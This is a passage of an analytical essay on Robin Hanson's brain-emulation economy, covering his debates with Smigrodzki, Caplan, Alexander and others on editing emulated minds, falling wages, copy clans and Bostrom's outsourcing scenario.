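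Smigrodzki replied that programs come in a bewildering variety of languages and structures, while ems would be minor variations on a theme. Hanson answered that nobody knows whether the different parts of a brain are all in the same "language". Later evidence supports both. Brains of the same species resemble each other closely, as the fly maps show, and the model of mouse visual cortex needed only a short recording to adapt to a new mouse. But the cells within one brain vary enormously. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million human brain cells into 3,313 groups according to which genes were active in them, and found great diversity among neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, the evolutionarily old regions near the base of the brain.

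In *sciam blog article*, Smigrodzki (2016) described the cortex as highly modular and probably running one fairly uniform algorithm, and the midbrain and everything below it as hardwired spaghetti. When Hanson objected that a few difficult parts could hold up the work for a long time, Smigrodzki agreed that these regions would be hard to decipher, but he thought they mattered little for intelligence, since they mainly exchange signals with the gut. They matter more than that, because the midbrain and brainstem contain most of the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline. These chemicals affect motivation, mood, alertness and learning, all of which an employer might want to change.

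The two also disagreed about whether brains are modular, without defining the word. Philosophers of psychology have argued over what counts as a module since Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Evolutionary psychologists use a looser definition than Fodor's and find modules in much more of the mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009). The practical question for someone editing a brain is how many other parts must change when one does.

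Smigrodzki's main evidence was the brain-machine interface. He wrote that researchers had used a few hundred electrodes and some software to bypass the cerebellum, the spinal cord and some deep structures, and had still moved a limb. Hanson replied that this was a single data point and no sign that the brain was more modular than ordinary software. Newer work, such as speech interfaces and the hippocampal implants, has added more data. But interfaces for movement usually record from the motor cortex, which still receives signals from the cerebellum, so they bypass much less than Smigrodzki supposed. They show that engineers can intercept the brain's signals near its outputs, where the boundaries are easiest to find.

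Away from the edges, recent evidence gives more support to Hanson's view. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, published recordings of 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas of 139 mice. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a striped patch on a screen. Signals about the patch appeared first in a limited set of mostly visual areas, but activity related to the mouse's choice, movement and reward spread across much of the brain. This makes it unlikely that an engineer will find a single decision module to replace, though it doesn't prove that every area takes part in the decision, because an area can be active without being necessary.

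Hanson's position has hardened since the exchange. In June 2016 he said only that nobody knew brains to be more modular than software. In his later essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he says they are less modular. A programmer who needs a new function can write it as a separate piece of code in a blank file. Evolution could not add code this freely, because neurons take up space and use energy. Adding a function meant growing more brain, deleting something or packing the existing functions together more efficiently. Hanson argues that over millions of years this produced code that is well organised and resistant to damage, but very hard to take apart.

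Smigrodzki also argued that brains organise themselves, with a few general principles acting on experience to produce the huge, detailed structure of an adult mind, so an engineer would need to learn only the principles. He guessed that the genetic change from a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's might fit into 9 kilobytes. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* sets out the broader view, in which the brain's specialised modules come mostly from learning. Hanson replied that many programs learn too, and that old statistical software would be just as hard to abstract from as old financial software. The principles might also depend on masses of implementation detail.

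Engineers know every line of the code that trains a large language model, and that code is tiny beside the finished network, much as Smigrodzki would expect. Yet they understand only some of what the trained network does, and often can't change one ability without disturbing others. Similarly, knowing how a mind learns would help someone build a new one, but it would give them much less control over what an existing mind has learned. If modules come from learning, they will also differ from person to person, which makes a standard replacement harder to fit.

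Smigrodzki's best point seems to be that whole sciences are devoted to describing brains, while old programs come with only a few remarks by their programmers. Those sciences will have advanced a great deal before anyone can emulate a person. Hanson did not answer this point, and the object-code comparison leaves it out. To build an emulation that learns, researchers must already know how synapses change and which chemicals control the change. They may know little about how the whole brain thinks, but they will at least know what some parts of the emulation's code represent.

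### Software rot and old minds

In the same exchange, Hanson asked whether Smigrodzki believed in software rot, the tendency of programs to become fragile and hard to change as programmers adapt them. Hanson thinks the same thing happens to brains, product designs and species. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected that Linux began as a way to run Unix on one kind of personal computer and, after decades of patching, runs much of the internet. He said programmers often rewrite programs from scratch because writing code is more fun than reading it.

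In *Why Does Software Rot?*, Hanson answers by distinguishing architecture from content. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest of a system, and architecture is everything else. He thinks Linux lasted because its core architecture suited a stable problem and nobody had to change it. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, a 2025 podcast interview, he still argued that large programs inevitably rot.

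Hanson expects minds to rot slowly. He sees little sign of rot in the evolved machinery that people learn with, but thinks that what they learn gradually makes them less flexible. He expects that after a few centuries of experience, an em could no longer compete with younger ones and would have to retire. Smigrodzki thought engineers could keep an em's important memories and attitudes and remove the "cruft". Hanson's remedy doesn't require understanding the em's mind, because an operator can restore an earlier saved copy. Ems who become depressed or lovesick might also be restored this way instead of being treated. The drawback is that the restored copy lacks everything the em learned after the copy was saved.

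A result from machine learning suggests that rot may be real and fairly easy to treat. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained standard artificial neural networks on long series of new tasks and found that the networks gradually lost their ability to learn. The researchers prevented this by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units, without needing to know what any unit had learned. Nobody knows whether a similar method would work on an emulated brain. Nobody knows, either, how much of old people's inflexibility comes from accumulated learning, which would also affect ems, rather than from ageing cells, which ems could avoid.

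### How to find an edit without a theory

Smigrodzki complained that in neuroscience it takes six months to two years to alter a mouse, see what happens and start the next round. A programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes, which is at least 50,000 times faster. Experiments on an emulation would take somewhere in between, depending on how fast the emulation ran and how long the effects took to appear.

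To test an edit, an operator would save the em's complete state and load it onto two machines. Given the same inputs and the same sequence of random numbers, the two copies would behave identically. The operator would then alter one copy, perhaps by making a certain receptor respond 5% more strongly, give both the same week's work and compare the results. Even a meaningless change will make the copies drift apart, so the operator should also give the unaltered copy a tiny random disturbance. The operator would repeat the comparison from many saved states and keep the edit if the altered copies did better on average.

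Comparing copies is far more sensitive than comparing strangers. Suppose an edit raises a test score by 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on an IQ scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment on unrelated people needs this many in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

The two numbers in brackets come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If each altered copy has an unaltered twin, and the twins' scores correlate at ρ, most of the variation cancels out:

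n = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²

| Correlation between paired scores | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 785 |
| 0.9 | 157 |
| 0.99 | 16 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has an em to test. With as few as 16 pairs, the small-sample correction adds about two more. People who take a good IQ test twice get scores that correlate at only about 0.9, so copies would probably need a long battery of tests to reach 0.99. The correlation could be much lower for work that depends on a single lucky idea.

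A firm that tests many edits will also mistake some useless ones for improvements. If it tests 1,000 useless edits at the 5% level, about 50 will appear to have an effect, and about 25 of those will look like improvements. Dividing the threshold by 1,000 solves the problem and raises the number of pairs needed from 16 to about 48, which is still very few. The results would apply mainly to one copy clan, meaning all the copies descended from one person, because the same edit could affect another person's brain differently. This limit might not matter to a clan with millions of working members.

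Slow side effects are harder to catch. An edit that helps for a month might cause depression after five years. At a thousand times human speed, five years take less than two days, so the firm can wait. At four times human speed, about the fastest that today's chips might allow, five years take 15 months. Early experimenters would therefore be tempted to use edits before anyone knew their long-term effects.

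How much these edits could change a mind depends on whether their effects add together. If they do, fifty edits worth 0.1 standard deviations each would raise an average person by five standard deviations, above all but about one in 3.5 million people. If the edits interfere with one another, most of that gain disappears. Hanson's prediction that tweaks will add little value therefore depends on an assumption about how their effects combine, as well as on how many tweaks there are.

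Animal breeding gives some reason to doubt him. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised a 1957 strain of chicken and a 2005 commercial strain on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds of the 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and those of the 2005 strain weighed 4.2. Breeders had achieved most of this by choosing which birds to mate, and the result was far outside the original range even though they understood little about how chickens grow. They also produced birds prone to lameness and heart failure. Emulations may be harder to change this much, because job performance may be more complex than weight, and breeders could draw on natural variation that had already survived in living birds.

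### Drugs, genes and lost sleep

Small changes to brain chemistry already alter personality and learning. In a trial published in 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues gave depressed patients the antidepressant paroxetine or a placebo. Patients on the drug became less neurotic and more extraverted. Their neuroticism fell nearly seven times as much as that of placebo patients whose depression had improved to the same degree, so the change was not just a result of feeling less depressed.

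Motivation can shift in the same way. Doctors prescribe drugs that imitate dopamine to some patients with Parkinson's disease to improve their movement, but a minority become compulsive gamblers, shoppers or eaters. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in 2010 and found such disorders in 17% of those on these drugs and 7% of the others.

Genes can affect learning too. In 1999 a group led by Joe Tsien at Princeton gave mice extra copies of a gene for one component of a receptor involved in strengthening synapses. The mice learned and remembered better on several tests. Another team later reported that the mice also reacted more strongly to persistent pain, an effect that tests of learning alone would not have shown.

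People don't always notice when they have changed. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, volunteers who slept six hours a night for two weeks became as inattentive as people who had missed one or two nights of sleep, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. An em with a similar impairment might sincerely say it felt fine, so an operator would have to measure its work instead of relying on its account.

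Emulation would allow far more precise changes than medicine does. A pill reaches the whole brain and much of the body, whereas an operator could alter one receptor on one type of cell in one region. But decades of looking for drugs that make healthy people smarter have produced little beyond modest stimulants. Evolution may already have found most of the easy improvements. In a 2009 essay on human enhancement, Bostrom and Sandberg suggested looking for changes that evolution had reason to avoid in the past but that make sense now. For example, a brain that used twice as much energy could have caused an early human to starve, but in an emulation it would only increase the operator's electricity bill.

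Another objection to treating drugs as a guide is that minds evolved to withstand the disturbances animals actually meet, such as injury, fever, hunger and old age, rather than a change to a constant in every synapse at once. Scattered cell loss may do little harm for years, but weakening inhibition across the whole cortex can cause a seizure within minutes. Drugs in use are also a selected sample of possible changes, because those that wreck minds are screened out before sale.

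This objection suggests that emulated minds are easier to change than to improve. Most untested edits would do nothing or do damage, and some could alter a person's values without affecting test scores. The objection is a much weaker reason to expect few useful edits, because an operator can discard thousands of failures and keep one success.

### What each kind of edit requires

Editing becomes more demanding as it moves from adjusting the existing brain to redesigning it.

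| Edit | Example | What the editor must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-like change to the whole brain | Make all serotonin receptors of one type more sensitive | Which number in the neuron model represents the receptor |
| Change to one region or cell type | Speed up learning in the hippocampus | Roughly what the region does, and its update rules |
| Removal | Delete areas that a job does not use | Almost nothing, if tests cover everything the job needs |
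| Module replacement | Run a cheaper program in place of the cerebellum | All the signals in and out, what the region stores and how it learns |
| New module | Add a memory for exact text | What signals the rest of the brain can learn to use |
| Reorganisation | Merge the memories of two copies | How the subsystems together produce thought |

The changes in the first two rows are tweaks in Hanson's sense. Researchers have made crude versions of both in living animals and could test them as soon as they had a working emulation. An error would usually leave the architecture intact, and the operator could reload the saved copy.

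Removal is a bigger problem for Hanson's picture. He has guessed elsewhere that for many jobs an operator could remove 50% to 90% of an em's brain modules before its performance suffered too much. Surgery offers some support for this, since children who lose one cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy often go on to walk, talk and attend school. An operator could find what to remove by silencing one piece at a time, as Shiu and colleagues did with neurons in their model fly. This requires no theory of the brain, so it would be possible in Hanson's era of poor understanding. But a mind missing half its modules may not stay near the human range, particularly if it lost parts that matter for friendship or boredom but not for a job such as contract law.

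Replacing a module takes much more knowledge, for the reasons discussed earlier for brain prostheses. An editor could train a network to imitate a brain region without anyone understanding the region's algorithm, but would still have to understand how the region connects to the rest of the brain and what it stores.

Adding a module is easier than replacing one in one respect, because a new module doesn't have to match an original. The brain can learn to use its signals, as people learn to use those from a cochlear implant. However, the module has to be better than a tool on a screen. An em can already look up exact text in a search window, so a direct connection would have to save enough time or effort to justify the risk.

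Hanson's claim is strongest for reorganisation. Nothing since 2016 suggests that anyone is close to understanding how a brain's subsystems together produce a human mind. But he may be wrong to treat everything short of reorganisation as minor. Drug-like changes and removals could change a mind substantially with very little understanding of how it works, and replacing a module would require understanding only that module.

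### Consent and suffering in trials on copies

Testing 1,000 edits on 48 pairs each would mean running 48,000 altered copies of someone, most with changes that do nothing or do harm. If emulations can suffer, the tests could cause a great deal of suffering, much of it in copies too impaired to describe it.

In his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg proposed that people should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Mistakenly hurting a system that feels is much worse than wasting some effort to protect one that doesn't. He applied this rule to animals as well, so an emulated mouse would deserve the same protections as a laboratory mouse. He also pointed out that emulation makes better pain relief possible, because an experimenter could block the relevant neural activity without a drug's side effects. But a trial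 designed to change mood or motivation can't block all the activity it is meant to study.

Consent is difficult even when everyone means well. The original person can agree before the copying, and every copy will remember having agreed. But medical volunteers can also leave a trial, and a copy could leave only if the operator gave it a way to stop. It is also unclear what stopping would mean. Restoring the earlier saved state erases the memory of the harm, but the altered copy still lived through it and does not continue after the restoration.

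Some edits also undermine consent. If an edit makes a worker more agreeable, the altered copy is more likely to approve of it, so its approval is poor evidence that the edit was acceptable. An unaltered copy from the same saved state would be a better judge because it still has the values the subject had before the trial. It could watch the altered copy's behaviour and be given the power to end the experiment.

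Rules like these would bind only people willing to follow them. In 1994 Hanson wrote that combining drug-like changes or even torture with reruns from identical starting points might alter uploads' values very quickly. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected it would be unnecessary because people vary enough that investors could look for those who already had the values they wanted. But he thought someone would probably use such methods if they worked. A stolen copy would be especially vulnerable, because the thief could run the trials in private and delete the subjects afterwards.

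## Hanson's economy of copied workers and the incentive to alter them

Whoever pays to test edits on thousands of copies will want a return. In Hanson's economy that return could be enormous, because copies of one person might hold millions of jobs. He based this conclusion, and the rest of his scenario, on an argument about wages that he first made in 1994.

### Why wages fall

Hanson imagines that somebody offers to pay for a copy of his contract lawyer, who is already an em. He supposes that she doesn't care either way about having more people like herself around, and that the copy starts with no possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. If wages are high enough, she can agree even though the copy starts out in debt, because it can repay a loan for its own hardware. In symbols, she agrees whenever

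w ≥ c + d + m

where w is the copy's yearly wage, c is the cost of running it, d is its loan repayments and m is the least she would want it to have for itself.

Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and pushes w down a little. She keeps agreeing to copies until w falls to c + d + m. Most ems might refuse to take part, but that would make little difference as long as the willing ones are too numerous to agree to keep wages up. The wage falls to about the lowest that any capable em will accept, and that em's copies get a large share of the jobs.

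As an invented example, suppose clients spend $10 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, and 100,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. One of them becomes an em. Running a copy costs $2,000 a year (far less than it would on today's hardware), the loan costs $500, and she wants each copy to have at least $1,500 for itself, so her threshold is $4,000. With a million lawyers, the wage is $10,000. Few humans would accept that, but it is still above her threshold, so the copying continues until there are 2.5 million lawyers and the wage is $4,000.

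Suppose a second lawyer, just as good, is content for her copies to have $500 each, which makes her threshold $3,000. Her copies multiply to 3.3 million, and the first lawyer's copies can no longer find work at a wage they would accept.

The same thing happens in trades that no em has learned. If the wage is high enough to cover training as well, someone will lend an em the money to learn the trade and then copy the trained worker. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. He thinks this will happen by the time about 1,000 people have become ems and the tweaks he assumes have become available.

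Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued over whether laws could prevent this. James Hughes, a bioethicist, wanted governments to limit copying and redistribute wealth. Hanson answered that high wages would prevent most ems from existing. In the example above, a minimum wage of $40,000 would leave work for 250,000 lawyers instead of 2.5 million. Hughes accepted the trade-off because he thinks only existing people have rights. Hanson thinks creating people whose lives are worth living is good, so he counts the missing ems as a loss.

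Hughes also wanted laws to limit the working week to 50 hours, ban loyalty drugs and reserve 30% of an em's processing time for its own interests. These laws would rule out some of the most profitable edits. Hanson doubted that regulation could raise wages more than about tenfold, because the reward for evading it would grow with the gap between regulated and unregulated wages. His doubt seems reasonable if countries compete, since one permissive country could supply em labour to all the others.

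### What an edit is worth

A firm pays to find an edit once, and then gains from every copy that uses it. If N copies each earn w a year and the edit raises their output by a fraction g, the profit in the first year is roughly

profit ≈ N × w × g − S

where S is the cost of the search. Testing 1,000 candidate edits on 48 pairs of copies each, for a week, takes 96,000 copy-weeks. If a copy costs $4,000 a year, that comes to about $7.4 million. Rounding S up to $10 million leaves something for the researchers. The table shows what a 1% gain would be worth at that wage, purely as an illustration.

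| Copies using the edit | Gain in the first year | Profit after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $40,000 | −$9.96 million |
| 250,000 | $10 million | 0 |
| 1 billion | $40 billion | $39.99 billion |

With a billion copies, the search would pay for itself within a year even if the edit raised output by only 0.00025%. But a trial of this size couldn't detect such a small effect, because halving the effect quadruples the number of pairs needed. A very large clan could therefore afford to look for effects much smaller than any it could measure.

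Falling wages do not necessarily weaken the incentive. In the lawyer example, clients still spend $10 billion in total, so a 1% gain across the profession is worth $100 million a year at any wage. Copying increases the number of workers a single discovery can help. An edit that suits only one human lawyer's brain is worth $1,000 a year, but once copies of one lawyer hold nearly all the jobs, an edit that suits her brain is worth nearly $100 million a year.

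It is less clear who would keep the money. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, imagined researchers who cut an em's computing needs by 10% and charge the altered copies 5% of their wages. If those copies took over an industry, the researchers would collect 5% of its wages until someone produced a better em. To do so, they would have to keep others from using the edit, and Hanson expects illegal copying to be a serious problem even for whole ems. If the edit leaked, it would still spread, but competition would pass the gain on to customers, and every clan would need the edit just to keep up.

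### Selecting people, copies and values

Employers could get much of what they want by copying exceptional people instead of editing anyone. Even if the effects of fifty small edits added up fully, they would only take an average person to the one-in-3.5-million level calculated earlier. With more than eight billion people alive, over 2,000 are already at that level on any normally distributed trait. An employer who can copy one of them gets the benefit of all fifty edits without the trials or side effects.

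Employers can also select among copies. They could train a thousand copies of one person in a thousand different ways and then copy only the best. Hanson therefore expects ems to want a lot of variation among trainees and very little among finished workers.

The same process also selects for values. The second lawyer in the example was no better at law, but she won the market because she expected less for her copies. Hanson expects wages to keep falling until the dominant values are those of the few capable people most willing to work for little and to "value life even when life is hard". Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, who are the most likely to repay. After that, values could change only as fast as people's values shift with age or under extreme conditions, unless someone edits them.

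Hanson thinks that over many rounds of copying, the winners will be the ems who get the best long-term return on their money, including money spent on leisure that makes them more productive. So he does not expect ems to become as poor as possible. An em who makes copies just because she likes having them will have more copies for a while but less wealth in the end. Hanson also warns people who are reluctant to copy themselves to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage".

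A clan that refuses edits could face the same decline. Suppose its rivals find a 1% improvement every subjective year, and competition passes every gain on to customers. An unedited lawyer's income would fall from $4,000 to $2,500, just enough to cover running costs and the loan, in about 47 subjective years. For ems who think a thousand times faster than people, that is 17 calendar days. The clan could then live on its savings, run more slowly or accept the edits.

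Selection, unlike editing, is also limited by the people available to copy. Once every leading clan descends from someone extraordinary, few better people are left to find, and a small edit could decide which clan gets the work.

### Slavery and docile workers

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks this competition would select for obedience. On the economics site Econlib (2016), he argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them.

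In another post on Econlib, Caplan argues that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would at first decide whom to copy and what conditions the copies would face. Caplan thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know what each worker can do. Employers could find out what an em can do by making a few dozen copies, telling them to excel or die, and recording the results. They could then threaten every other copy with pain for falling short of those results. Caplan doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

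Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, that slave owners historically used pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more freedom and kept some of their earnings, because their owners needed them to show initiative. He expects most em jobs to be complex. Low wages also leave an owner little to take. In the lawyer example, an owner could seize at most the $1,500 a year that each copy has for itself, and would have to pay for guards and monitoring out of that.

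The argument about complex jobs is good, but some of Hanson's history is weak. He writes that slaves made up about 10% of the population in the American South, but in the 1860 census they were about a third of the population of the slave states. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economist Bradley Hansen (2016) called some of the review's statements "simply wrong". Hanson's alternative to slavery isn't very reassuring either. He thinks debt would motivate workers well enough, but he also says that most slavery today is debt bondage, and many of his ems would start life owing money.

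Caplan's best counterexample, which he discusses on Econlib, is the Soviet nuclear programme, where scientists did brilliant work under threat of death. It shows that fear doesn't always ruin complex work. But those scientists also received large rewards, and many believed in the project, so fear may not be why they were productive. Monitoring ems would also be difficult. In a comment on Caplan's argument, Peter McCluskey pointed out that a human owner who checked on ems once a day would see them about once every three or four of their years. The owner would need other ems as supervisors, and those supervisors might sympathise with the workers.

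Hanson also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first ems would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. This would make slavery less likely at first, but he admitted that it would offer little protection later. If the law allowed slavery, copies of one capable enslaved em could fill every slave job.

The two also disagreed about personality. After checking five random pages of the book, Caplan judged 80% of the claims wrong. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted Caplan as disagreeing with 63%, or 31% after excluding disagreements that came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He had also found that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which makes workers less productive.

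Hanson is probably right about unedited minds, because an employer who can only choose among existing people has to accept traits that occur together. An edit might separate those traits and produce a worker who is obedient, calm and inventive. Hanson and Caplan agree that competition would favor the most productive combination of people, tweaks and training, but Hanson's evidence comes almost entirely from unaltered people.

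### Clans, teams and one-hour workers

Assuming ems stay close to human, Hanson predicts a society that differs from ours mainly because its members can be copied and run at different speeds. He expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy clans. Ems would trust their clans more than people trust their families, so clans would manage money, negotiate pay and take legal responsibility for their members. Clans could also give unusually good advice, because millions of copies would have faced much the same choices about jobs and partners.

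Firms would often copy whole teams. Once people from several clans have learned to work well together, copying them all saves the time needed to form new working relationships. In the larger labour markets, team members would start together, socialise mostly with one another and retire together, which would keep their performance predictable.

In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson writes that at any moment most ems will be "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, largely because they need no time off. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon. The hospital saves a copy of the surgeon after a good night's sleep, runs it until it gets tired, then deletes the tired version and starts again from the saved one. Employers would still need longer-lived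 workers wherever experience with customers or tools matters.

Spurs could also keep secrets. Suppose one em wants to convince another of something without revealing the evidence. Each sends a spur into a sealed computer, where the first em's spur shows the evidence to the second's. Only a yes or a no comes out, and both spurs then end.

Hanson expects ems to think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember an afternoon, much like forgetting a party after drinking too much. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Ronald Bailey doubts that copies would accept this calmly, since each would be a complete mind with its own identity, though he adds that a spur would have little time or computing power to rebel. A better answer for Hanson is that employers would choose to copy people who don't mind being deleted. But someone could sincerely agree in the morning and feel differently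 as the copy facing deletion. Employers could test for this by running copies, but some of those copies would presumably be terrified.

Hanson expects ems' speeds to cluster into classes, each roughly eight times faster than the one below, because faster ems cost more to run and ems at very different speeds can hardly hold a conversation. Managers would run fast to coordinate more work, and speed would become a mark of status. Giving every em one vote would work badly, so he suggests weighting votes by speed.

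Ems would need to live close together. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to an em running at a thousand times human speed. That is about the longest delay a natural conversation allows. Most ems would therefore crowd into a few dense cities and meet in virtual reality. The hardware would produce so much heat that cooling pipes would fill about half of each city's volume.

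Hanson expects old ems whose minds have become inflexible to retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it would cost 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings would cover indefinitely. The em would experience about one week every 20 years. The main danger to it would be a war or collapse.

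Hanson expects the em economy to double about every month. Factories today can make their own mass in comparable equipment in one to three months, and he thinks they could make hardware for new workers just as quickly. Caplan objects that shortages, regulation and zoning would slow this down, and he gives a monthly doubling at most a one-in-a-million chance even if ems exist. Hanson replies that growth has already sped up enormously twice, with farming and with industry, despite obstacles that might have seemed permanent. These precedents make one in a million look far too low, though they don't establish that the economy would double monthly. The wage argument depends only on copying being cheap, so it holds even if growth is much slower.

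Humans would earn almost nothing from work in this economy, but they would own nearly all of it at the start. Hanson thinks most could retire comfortably if they held shares or other assets whose value rose with the em economy. Caplan points out on Econlib that thousands of subjective years might pass in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be about 40% a year. Hanson answers that he offers a "reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

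### Would altered workers stay human?

Alexander accepts most of Hanson's picture but doubts that ems would stay human for long. An operator could give them a stimulant's focusing effect in only the brain regions where it helps. Antidepressants already reduce sexual desire, so he expects employers to switch it off almost immediately. His worst case is an employer who controls the reward centre of each worker's brain and can make work feel better than anything else. Alexander considers that worse than slavery, because such workers would never want to think about anything except their task.

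Hanson replied that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. People who take breaks get more done, and this does not seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Love and friendship help people form the relationships that much of working life depends on. Hanson also said that Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full time as a psychiatrist, was the sort of person an em economy would want to copy unchanged. He therefore expects competition to favour repairing and reusing the mind's existing parts, though he offers no assurances about the long term.

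This argument is good for workers who live for years but much weaker for spurs, who Hanson says would do most of the work. A copy that exists for an hour has little use for friendship or rest, and its employer doesn't need to worry about side effects that appear after a month. The employer could keep a human-like original, let it sleep and see friends, and give the stimulant only to the copies made from it each morning. Most working minds might then no longer be human-like, even if the originals stayed that way for a long time.

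Hanson could reply that even an hour of skilled work sometimes needs a wandering mind. Employers could test this for each job by comparing altered and unaltered spurs, and these would be the quickest and cheapest trials to run. They would probably keep the full human mind for some tasks, such as negotiation or research, and narrow it for routine ones.

### How reliable the forecast is

The physicist Richard Jones doubted both the technology and the social science. Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems* quotes his argument that chips keep their digital states separate from the underlying physics only because engineers designed them that way. Nobody designed brains, so Jones thinks their basic unit of computation is the molecule. Hanson answered that evolution also produces modules and simple interfaces, as in organs, and that artificial ears work without copying every molecule. But artificial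 ears only supply an input to the brain, so they provide little evidence about how much detail a copy of the brain would need.

According to Hanson, Jones also thinks economics is unreliable once technology changes society this much. Hanson calls this "generic skepticism" and prefers to trust the experts in each field. The objection is weaker against the wage argument than against the predictions about marriage, religion and personality. The wage argument requires only cheap copying, competition and a few willing ems, so it would hold even in a very unfamiliar society. The other predictions rest on studies of which people are most productive today, and those studies would be a much less useful guide if employers altered the traits directly.

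Alexander's check of an earlier set of predictions supports this caution. Hanson had praised the predictions John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later, but Alexander found that only eight of the 28 were even partly correct. Hanson makes modest claims for his own analysis, which he expects to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10% overall.

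Hanson has largely kept to the scenario. His 2025 podcast remarks on software rot fit its assumption that complex minds are hard to redesign, and in 2026 he gave a talk titled *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But he has become less definite about what will be copied. The book assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that AI would probably cause the next great jump in growth, perhaps as brain emulations or in "more alien forms". The wage argument would apply equally to those forms, since any worker that firms can copy cheaply pushes wages towards the cost of running it.

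## Outsourced mental functions and merged copies: the scenarios of Bostrom and Shulman

In Hanson's scenario, employers copy their workers, speed them up and perhaps narrow them, but each worker is still a single mind. In 2004 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later co-wrote the roadmap, considered minds that could trade their parts as well as their labour. His paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways competition might eliminate everything people value about being alive while the economy kept growing. In one, minds give up all their pleasures to work. In the other, they hand their mental functions to outside specialists, one at a time, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. Bostrom returned to both in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

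### How a mind could outsource itself

The outsourcing scenario begins some time after the first emulations. Neuroscientists, some of them emulations themselves, learn to isolate a module from one emulated mind and connect it to modules from others. At first, each connection requires training. Modules that follow a common standard connect faster, which makes them more productive, so more suppliers adopt the standard.

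In Bostrom's scenario, ems then start outsourcing mental functions they used to perform themselves, sending arithmetic to one company and conversation to another. Eventually they hire an executive module that reads their goals and runs their lives better than they could. Some ems prefer to do their own thinking, as some people like to grow their own vegetables. Bostrom calls them hobbyists and expects them to lose out if money keeps flowing to more efficient competitors.

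The lawyer from Hanson's economy shows when this would pay. If c is her yearly running cost, s the share of it that goes on one module, and u the fraction of the time she uses that module, renting is worthwhile when

s·c·(1 − u) + g > k

where g is the value of any improvement in quality and k is the cost of connecting to the rented module and checking its work. Suppose her arithmetic takes up 5% of her hardware and she uses it 2% of the time. At $2,000 a year, her own module costs $100 and a fair share of a rented one costs $2. She saves $98 even if the rented module is no better than hers.

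For a function she uses constantly, u is close to 1 and renting saves almost nothing, so she would rent only if the replacement were better or cheaper to run. She would therefore outsource rarely used skills first, and attention and moment-to-moment judgement last, if at all. This is a problem for Bostrom's argument, because attention and judgement seem the most closely tied to consciousness.

Bostrom imagines the outsourcing of mental functions ending in an enormously sophisticated economy with nobody in it to benefit, "a Disneyland without children". He presents this as an extreme possibility and doesn't say how likely it is.

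### What the argument assumes

Bostrom needs four premises:

- Minds can exchange signals through standard interfaces.
- Specialised modules do better or cheaper work, even after the cost of connecting them.
- Keeping a human-like set of functions together brings no advantage large enough to outweigh this.
- Nobody coordinates to stop the process.

Standard interfaces look possible for some functions. In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues scanned people watching the same film and found a mathematical transformation that aligned activity in different people's visual areas. They could then use patterns learned from other people's brains to identify which part of the film someone was watching. But the study tested perception, where everyone receives much the same input. Nobody has found a shared code for plans or goals, which an executive module would have to read.

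People already outsource a good deal of mental work through words and screens. Using a calculator doesn't make them less conscious, because their brains keep running whether or not they do the sums themselves. But an em might save money by deleting the part of its brain it no longer uses, which could make it less conscious.

Gains from specialisation are plausible, since most of the modern economy depends on them, but some connections would have to be very fast. Neighbouring areas of cortex exchange signals within about 10 milliseconds. For an em running at a thousand times human speed, this is 10 microseconds, in which light travels 3 kilometres. To allow for a round trip, a company renting out part of such an em's cortex would need its hardware within 1.5 kilometres of the em, and closer in practice. Arithmetic could tolerate much longer delays, because the em only has to send a question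 and wait for the answer.

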